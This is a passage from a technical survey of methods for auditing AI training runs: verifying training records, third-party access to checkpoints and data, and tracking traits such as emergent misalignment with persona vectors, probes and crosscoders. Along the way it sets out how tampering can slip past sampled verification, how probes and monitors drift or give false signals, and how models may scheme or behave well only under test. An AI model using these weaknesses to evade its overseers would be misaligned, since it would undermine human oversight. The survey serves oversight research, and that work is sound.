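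*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer save checkpoints and the list of batches used between them, so that a verifier can rerun a few segments of training and check whether they produce the saved checkpoints. The paper argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, but other researchers found a counterexample within a year. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

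Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which was to catch a trainer willing to spend any feasible amount of computation on the deception. They combined three checks. For a stretch that starts at weights W₀ and supposedly ends at W₁, the verifier repeats the training, arrives at Ŵ₁ and computes

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_1 - W_1 \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_1 - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W_1 - W_0 \rVert\right)}$$

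The error is the gap between the two end points divided by the average distance travelled. Even an honest record gives a small, nonzero error because of rounding.

The second check takes much less computation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and then slowly forgets it, so the verifier tests whether the model predicts each stretch of data best at the checkpoint immediately after it. The third check makes the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. If a trainer changes one document, the entire order changes and no longer matches the checkpoints. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the second and third checks together use 1.3% of the original computation. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion weights, and caught all the published attacks they simulated.

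What they couldn't catch was a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and this matters a lot because a handful of examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. The weakness affects any method that relies on sampling. If a trainer has faked a share s of all stretches and the verifier checks k of them at random, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching at least one at

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

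With thirty checks, a verifier has about a 96% chance of catching a trainer who faked a tenth of the run, but only a 3% chance of catching one who tampered with a single stretch in a thousand. These figures assume that the verifier draws the stretches after the trainer has committed to the record, and that tampering shows up clearly on replay. Very small changes to the weights could pass as rounding error.

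Newer methods try to make tampering harder. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a signed fingerprint of the weights, optimizer state and data at every update, then replay a random sample of the updates. This slowed a two-billion-weight run by at most 19%. Their fast version runs the signing program on the trainer's own machines and relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with it, but a well-resourced company might be able to.

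Open-1B's exact replay removes the rounding problem, since even one wrong bit counts as a failure. But someone has to check every step, and at the published speeds, a single GPU of the kind used for training would need about 15 minutes per step and nearly two and a half years for the run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose sharing the work among many volunteers. A full check would prove that the declared data produced the model, but wouldn't reveal whether that data contained something harmful.

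Liu and Sharma designed their method to keep the details of training private, but the others let the verifier see material that many developers want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, would also keep this material secret, but they are still too slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this extra computation in *zkLLMPoT* by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. This stops a developer from swapping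 in a different checkpoint after seeing the test, but it doesn't show how the checkpoint was produced.

An outsider can get good evidence that the records are real for pretraining at around one or two billion weights. This is harder for reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues exclude because the model writes its own data during training, so nobody can fix the data order in advance.

### Apollo's three tiers of access

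Outsiders currently rarely have enough access for authenticity to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that they rarely if ever receive training data, models' chains of thought, access to model internals or even basic documentation of training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes expanding access gradually through three kinds of assessment.

In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them and return the answers, or give them direct access so they can follow up on what they find. Direct access is more useful, but both expose the models' raw chains of thought, which a competitor could use in bulk to train a copy.

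A data inspection covers the fine-tuning datasets, the reinforcement learning tasks and their scoring, and the rollouts. Apollo's main argument for it is that a test can show a model playing along only during that test. If the same reasoning appears in the rollouts, training may have been rewarding it. This kind of assessment exposes the most valuable secrets, because an outsider can't make sense of rollouts without knowing how the developer computes the reward signal, sizes its batches and filters bad attempts. Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secrets. Some are valuable only in bulk, and a developer can protect them by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting what leaves them. Others fit into a few sentences, and these need confidentiality agreements because technical barriers can't stop an inspector from remembering them.

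A process review looks at the developer's decisions, such as adding nicer-looking examples after finding alarming reasoning. Each repair may be reasonable, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to make its reasoning look clean. Reviewers need a log of what the developer saw and how it responded. Apollo expects companies to share such logs, possibly redacted, more readily than data.

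Apollo suggests starting data inspections with a small part of the training data. The developer and the inspector would find two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, for example in how often the model reasons about its grader, and the inspector would see only the data used between them. They could also practise on an outdated run, whose secrets have lost most of their value. Or the inspector could send grading instructions for the developer to run on the data, and receive only scores and a few selected examples.

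These are sensible ways to begin, but each has a limitation. A narrow slice works best for a sudden change with a local cause. If slight pressure across hundreds of tasks produced a trait, the slice may contain nothing unusual. Methods that work on an old run may fail on a newer model that writes down less of its reasoning. An inspector who sees only scores has to trust that the developer ran the instructions on all the data.

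Apollo raises several objections itself. Nobody knows how to test properly for a scheming model, even with full access, because there is no real one to study yet. Developers have little reason to open their runs to outsiders until the methods are proven, but outsiders need that access to develop the methods. Nobody knows how much repeated repair is too much in a process review. Apollo also doubts that developers would gain much from outside help, since they know their own systems better and already have good reasons to fix faults that hurt their products. It is more optimistic about delays, because outsiders can work during training instead of holding up a release.

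Another objection is that Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. A further objection is that few outsiders have the equipment for the larger experiments. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* gives this as the reason the company, in one case, asked outside experts to review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves. Anyone hoping to replay parts of a large run would face the same problem.

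### Rules on checks during training

The closest thing to a requirement is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points over a model's life, which they can define by training compute or stage of development. These evaluations are tests of the model, like Apollo's checkpoint evaluations, and developers can run them themselves.

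*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 with "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. It also cites an October 2026 Reuters report on AI companies' calls for independent reviews and the fight over how much of those reviews should become public. Apollo thinks regulation could make data inspections compulsory but doesn't expect it to come in time, so its plan relies on developers agreeing to them.

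## Choosing checkpoints and following a known trait through them

An auditor who already has a trait in mind, such as giving malicious advice, can look for the stretch of training where it appears and measure it at every checkpoint in that stretch.

The checkpoints need to be close together. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 40-step fine-tuning runs that taught models to write insecure code, with a checkpoint every five steps. Some of these models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. On average, they had learned 93% of the coding skill before that happened. In five of seven such runs, stopping at the right checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the wider misbehaviour. With only the first and last checkpoints, an auditor would have thought that the skill and the wider misbehaviour developed at the same time.

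### Changes that the loss curve hides

The overall loss is a poor guide to when a trait appears during training, because it averages over all the text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) argues that models make sudden improvements throughout training, but that these don't show up in the average loss because they happen at different times. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and by the direction in which the weights moved.

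POLCA starts by choosing directions in weight space. At regular intervals it finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply and adds it to a list, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is then roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \times \langle b,\ \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

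The first factor is how steeply the example's loss rises along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.01, that movement lowered the example's loss by 0.02. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, sums these contributions over the run, and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1, which is a separate skill. When they grouped digits by ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group, whereas one of POLCA's groups was 97% carries. About 36% of POLCA's groups improved suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, and none of the ordinary groups did. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's groups corresponded to things like commas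 after parenthetical phrases.

Malicious advice is very different from commas, and nobody has shown that POLCA can isolate a trait of that kind in a large model. For each direction, POLCA also discards every token whose loss rose along that direction, which was nearly half of the tokens in the addition experiment. An auditor worried that a model was losing a good habit, such as refusing dangerous requests, would have to change that step.

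### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability, the programme of Hoogland and colleagues, looks for transitions using a number that describes the model as a whole. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Take a checkpoint at a low point of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

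$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The region is a circle with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², the value of b doesn't matter, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. A model with more weights that have to be exactly right has a higher λ, so a change in λ during training suggests that the model's internal structure has become more or less intricate.

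Nobody can measure this volume directly for millions of weights. Researchers instead start at the checkpoint, take many noisy training steps while pulling the weights back towards the start, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big)$$

Here n is the number of training examples and β is a setting, usually 1/log n. The calculation typically takes hundreds or thousands of gradient computations per checkpoint, which is little compute for a small model but a lot for a thousand checkpoints of a large one. The result also depends on the size of the noise and the strength of the pull.

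Daniel Murfet, one of the programme's founders, reported that in very small networks the coefficient seemed to reveal a transition earlier than training or test performance did. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then used it to divide the training of a two-layer language model into stages, including one in which induction heads formed. An auditor can use the coefficient to find when something changed, but needs other tools to work out what changed.

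The theory behind it also has a gap. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, points out that the theory describes an ideal learner that weighs up all possible weight settings, whereas real training follows a single path through them. Still, the researcher John Wentworth gave a good safety reason to look for transitions in the same discussion. An observer can extrapolate where a model's behaviour is heading between transitions, but the extrapolation fails at a transition.

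### Induction heads and grokking

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) was an early study that followed a single mechanism through training. It measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this ability improved abruptly early in training. Induction heads formed in the same short window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads in the usual architecture, showed no abrupt improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. These results are good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two happened at the same time.

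In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network soon got its training examples right, but it failed on new ones for thousands more passes through the data and then quite suddenly succeeded. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network and found that it represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them using trigonometry. They then measured how much the network had relied on those frequencies earlier in training. This reliance grew gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed low. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

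With a measure like this, the researchers could have anticipated the jump, but they could build it only because they already understood the finished network. An auditor trying to find out when a fault in a released model began is in a similar position.

Later work suggests that internal signs don't always appear before the behavior does. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list that matched names with tasks, then some distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. Across the checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-weight model, a probe's accuracy at finding the right task in the activations rose from 26% to 97%, while the accuracy of the model's answers reached only 61%. But in a test they had specified in advance, they found no sign that the probe began to improve before the answers did. The probe was already above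 chance at the first checkpoint, so they could have missed an earlier start.

### Persona vectors

Character traits are harder to follow than mechanisms, because nobody can take a trait apart as Nanda and colleagues did with addition. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, proposed finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait, and measuring movement along it. For a trait such as "evil", the procedure is:

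1. Write instructions that ask the model to be evil, and others that ask for the opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. A second model judges the answers, and only coherent ones that show the intended character are kept.
3. Average the activations over each set of answers at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector v.
4. After some fine-tuning, run a fixed set of prompts through the new checkpoint and average its activations at the same layer.
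5. Subtract the original model's average on the same prompts, and take the part of the difference that lies along v:

$$\text{shift}_k = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on many datasets, some designed to produce a bad trait and others with narrower faults such as wrong answers to maths problems. The shift along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed that trait (0.76 to 0.97). Vectors for a different trait gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the shift isn't specific to the trait. Because these correlations compare models after fine-tuning, they don't show that the shift comes before the behaviour.

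The same directions exist early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits at 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. Some worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the released model. The evil vector was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Ordinary pretraining therefore produces an evil direction, so an auditor learns very little from finding one and needs to check whether later training moves the model along it.

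For some traits, the usual procedure gives no vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports such cases in open models and instead uses a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the same model.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

OpenAI researchers instead started with misbehaving models and searched for what had changed inside them. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

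In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the models with each feature to find those that made the original model malicious when added and made the fine-tuned models behave well when subtracted. Ten stood out, and the strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. The researchers named it "toxic persona".

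The rise in the feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning datasets tested. It also picked up problems that the main misalignment test missed. When good and bad training examples were mixed, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on other tests.

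The 5% result shows that the feature reacts to a smaller share of bad data than the test does. It doesn't show that the feature gives advance warning within a single run, because each mixture produced a separate model. Wang and colleagues also point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it at will, and were comparing models from before and after a short fine-tuning run. When the auditor doesn't know what to look for, a crosscoder may work better.

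Tracking a single feature as it rises also misses part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning several of these back up restores aligned behavior.

### Alarms during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested early warning more directly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They built directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and recorded the shift along each direction every ten training steps. They used 48 calibration runs to fit a formula that predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, and set an alarm to go off when the predicted rate rose above 6%.

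They then tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs with new datasets. It missed about 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and went off at about 5 of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off at or before the checkpoint where behavioural test results crossed the same threshold. The alarm can therefore help decide, with little compute, when to run the full tests, but it doesn't necessarily give advance warning, since it may go off at the same checkpoint as the tests.

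The low error rates are also partly due to the choice of data. The 12 runs that stayed safe all used lists of numbers, which are easy to tell apart from bad financial or professional advice. A separate comparison, with matched harmless and dangerous data, was harder because harmless training also moved the activations a long way. Only the pattern across all seven directions distinguished the two. The alarm may also need recalibrating for a new training method. The main runs used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. In runs that trained all the weights, the overall shift reached its full size within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

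Other warning signs have been less reliable. Earlier work had found that the LoRA weights turned sharply at around the moment when emergent misalignment began. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a sharp turn only in the first phase, even though the model seemed to become safe again quickly in the second. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They didn't test persona vectors, but any internal signal can look right or wrong for the same reason if the behaviour it's compared with depends on something as trivial as answer length.

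### When a probe stops working

Persona vectors, features and probes share a weakness because researchers fix a direction at one checkpoint and then use it at others. Training between those checkpoints may move the information elsewhere or change what the direction represents.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes degrade when a model is updated. Duan trained probes on two open models and kept the probes fixed while the models were updated further. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the combinations tested had lost at least 0.05 AUC, and about one in seven had fallen below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal information degraded most and those for refusal least. New probes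 trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the loss, so the models still represented what the original probes had been trained to detect.

Drift can be even faster in a model still in its main training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. At that rate, a probe built on one of Pythia's later public checkpoints would be near chance two checkpoints later.

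Some probes last much longer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models made from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set, XSTest. Duan's refusal probes, the most stable in Duan's study, used the same test set, so the two results largely agree. Broad distinctions like this one may survive better than fine ones, such as whether a text contains personal details. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) gives an example from pretraining, where a more complex probe for predicting a model's performance, fitted at step 400,000, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

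The position in the text where the auditor takes the activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes from base models worked almost as well after post-training while the model was processing a given text, but noticeably less well at the position where it was forming its answer. This drop is a particular concern for persona vectors, because they come from activations over the model's answers.

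Unlike a drop in AUC, a shift along a persona vector doesn't show that something is wrong, and it can combine a change in the model's answers with a change in how the model represents them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two by also running a fine-tuned model's answers through the original model. For one fine-tuned model, the answers had moved along a direction for assistant-like character by 0.63 standard deviations when the fine-tuned model processed them, but by only 0.06 when the original model did. An auditor with only the larger number could easily conclude that the model's character had changed a lot, when its answers had hardly changed in that respect.

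### Refitting the probe

The obvious remedy is to fit a new probe at every checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on code. The old probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while the refitted probe's fell only to 79%. Using the old probe alone would have made the decline look about twice as large.

Refitting needs labelled examples at each checkpoint. Duan avoided this by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, and Dingeto had similar success. The method suits probes that distinguish between texts, but it could ruin a persona-vector measurement, because a map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones may also remove the shift that the auditor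 wants to measure.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes less fragile from the start. Its probes take as input how an activation compares with the activations of fixed reference texts, instead of the raw activation. When all inputs shared one set of references, these probes lost far less accuracy after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. With local references, they did worse than ordinary probes on a 7-billion-weight model.

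Refitting a probe at each checkpoint can also create a false trend, because the probes may improve even if the trait stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their evil vectors appeared to get stronger after supervised fine-tuning, but they think this is probably because it's easier to extract a vector from a model that follows instructions. At very early checkpoints, the model couldn't write coherently enough for them to extract a vector at all, so the point at which a trait seems to appear partly depends on when the model learned to write.

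Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering experiment shows how large such an effect might be. They took questions that a Pythia model had answered wrongly and pushed its activations towards the right answer, towards the answer that the refitted probe picked out, or in a random direction. They then counted how often each push corrected the mistake.

| Training step | Corrected, pushing towards the right answer | Corrected, pushing towards the probe's answer | Corrected, random push |
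|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

Pushing towards the right answer already worked 80% of the time by step 8,000, so the large rise in the probe's column after that may not mean the model became much easier to correct. Much of the rise could come from the probe picking the right target more often, although the saved data aren't enough to tell. The researchers also changed the layer where they intervened between checkpoints, which can itself produce a trend. An auditor should fix the layer, the texts and the fitting procedure in advance, and report the old probe's results alongside those of the refitted ones.

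### Control directions and causal tests

Even a carefully measured shift needs a baseline, because fine-tuning on almost anything moves a model in some common direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. About half of each version's shift lay along a single shared axis, and even versions with opposite traits moved in broadly similar directions. Almost any fine-tuning will therefore shift a model along a persona vector that partly aligns with this axis.

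An auditor can check for this by measuring the shift along directions unrelated to the trait, and by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on harmless data of the same kind and length. Tsatsos measured 38 control directions built from unrelated labels. In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, so its rotation wasn't evidence that training had affected safety in particular. Another control is a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the probes on some of Tsatsos's data, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Differences between prompts can also mislead an auditor. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that just padding the prompt made old probes fail in much the same way as adapting the model to a task did.

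An auditor can also use steering to test whether a direction still affects behaviour. The earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found still pushed the released model towards the right trait, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. An auditor who looked only at the geometry might have dismissed them as unrelated. A direction that passes this test at both checkpoints is much safer to compare across them, but the test can't prove that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

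## Finding unexpected changes by comparing activations

Persona vectors and probes start from a trait someone has already named. To find a change nobody anticipated, an auditor needs a method that compares two checkpoints and lists the differences for a person to read. Most such methods run the same text through both checkpoints and compare the activations. An auditor can also compare the weights, but activations are easier to describe in words.

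Separate sparse autoencoders are hard to compare because entry 512 in one checkpoint's dictionary is unrelated to entry 512 in another's. *Learning to Read Out* had this problem with the output weights of a small Pythia model. A dictionary learned from the final checkpoint failed on the early ones, and 32 separate dictionaries shared no numbering. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains separate dictionaries, then matches entries that are active on the same texts. An entry with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as born. But two sparse autoencoders rarely learn the same entries even from the same activations, so some of these births may come from training the autoencoder rather than the model.

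### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. For each piece of text x, it takes the activations aᶜ(x) from every checkpoint c and combines them into one list f(x), which gives the strength of each feature. It then rebuilds every checkpoint's activations from that same list:

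$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^c$$

The function σ sets weak features to zero. All checkpoints share the code f, but each has its own decoder W_dec, so a feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. Write dᵢᶜ for the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. Training the crosscoder means minimizing

$$\sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_c \lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

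This is a sparse autoencoder's loss summed over the checkpoints, except that the cost of using a feature now grows with the length of its direction at each checkpoint. If a feature helps to rebuild only the later checkpoint's activations, the cheapest solution is to shrink its direction at the earlier checkpoint to almost nothing. The length of the direction, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates where in the run the feature exists. For two checkpoints, researchers usually report it as a share:

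$$\frac{\lVert d_i^2\rVert}{\lVert d_i^1\rVert + \lVert d_i^2\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the feature exists only at the later checkpoint, a value near 0 means it exists only at the earlier one, and 0.5 means both have it equally.

### Following features through pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints came from before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features, all from one middle layer. To check that a feature's decoder norm reflects how strongly a checkpoint represents it, they also trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' errors correlated with the norms at −0.87 on average, so features with larger norms were generally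 easier for the probes to detect.

Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random starting weights, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the model had mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss came close to the lowest value those statistics alone allow. Very few of the lasting features therefore formed while the loss was falling fastest.

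Simpler features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But in a sample of 100 features, the correlation between a language model's ratings of their complexity and when they peaked was only 0.31.

Most features also changed direction sharply at step 1,000. Their new directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones, and they rotated slowly afterwards. A probe that uses a fixed direction from step 500 would therefore probably be useless at step 2,000. A crosscoder can handle the change because it learns a separate direction for each checkpoint.

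Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's answers. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back, removing a few dozen features ruined the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. During training, features that detect plural nouns came first, and features that mark inserted phrases such as "near the desk" became important later. On a harder task, working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

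### Dating when a feature starts to matter

A feature can exist for a long time before it affects anything an auditor cares about. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) used fewer checkpoints and measured each feature's influence on a task. It studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. For each model, the researchers looked for points where accuracy on grammar tests jumped or the activations changed sharply. In Pythia, this gave checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features, some on pairs of checkpoints and some on three at a time.

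Each grammar question has one right and one wrong next token. The error score is

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

and a feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much m rises when the researcher sets that feature to zero. A positive effect means the feature was helping. Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from gradients. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

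$$\text{RelIE}^c = \frac{|\text{IE}^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}^{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at three checkpoints would get shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. These are some of the real values for Pythia:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
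| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features responded to particular word pieces, and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features shared by several languages partly replaced features for single languages. The timing of the changes is more useful to an auditor, because test scores alone would not have revealed it. Pythia's accuracy on these tests was above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level, but many of the most influential features changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

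To validate the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most influential features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The measure correlated with the actual ratio of damage at about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for decoder norms. Decoder norms are a fair guide to at which checkpoint a feature matters, but a direct estimate of its effect is better.

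But that estimate requires a task, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to test. An auditor could use decoder norms to find candidate features, then use the relative indirect effect to date those that look worrying. The formula also discards the sign of each effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would look the same as one that helped equally at both.

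Crosscoders also miss part of what the model computes. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with reconstructions from a crosscoder trained on three checkpoints, the loss rose by only 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint but by 0.54 at the 286-billion-token checkpoint. A rise of 0.54 means that the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability. The crosscoder was therefore least complete for the latest checkpoint, which is usually the one an auditor cares about most.

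Memory and computation limit how many checkpoints an auditor can compare. A three-checkpoint crosscoder for a billion-weight model took about 12 hours on one A100, a GPU from 2020. Ge and colleagues report that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so covering 1,000 of them would take about 30 times what their 32 took. An auditor would first have to choose which checkpoints to compare, using a measure that takes less computation, such as test scores or the local learning coefficient.

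Choosing a few checkpoints may be harder in reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to track the features most specific to a tuned model. Many of the top features at early checkpoints were still top features later in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning even adjacent checkpoints shared almost none. The study also found that reinforcement learning created few new features, so the turnover was largely a change in ranking. An auditor who compared only the start and end of reinforcement learning could still miss a feature that was prominent only in the middle.

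### Features that only look new

Features that a crosscoder finds only at the later checkpoint are the most obvious ones to investigate, but the crosscoder's training can make a concept look new when the earlier checkpoint already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens, both caused by the second term of the loss.

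They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 at the new checkpoint and 0.2 at the old one, and λ is 0.5. With the feature's activation held at 1, the crosscoder has to find the lengths p (new) and q (old) that minimize

$$(1-p)^2 + (0.2-q)^2 + 0.5\,(p+q)$$

The best p is 0.75. The best q would be −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so q is set to 0. The crosscoder therefore makes the concept look entirely new, even though it was already in the old checkpoint at a fifth of its later strength.

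In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate features, one for each checkpoint. The loss does not prevent this, because a shared feature with a direction of length 1 at both checkpoints adds 2λ to the loss when it is on, and two exclusive features of length 1 together add the same amount. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

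They developed a check called latent scaling. For a feature that seems to exist only in the new model, it finds the multiple β of that feature which best fits some target y:

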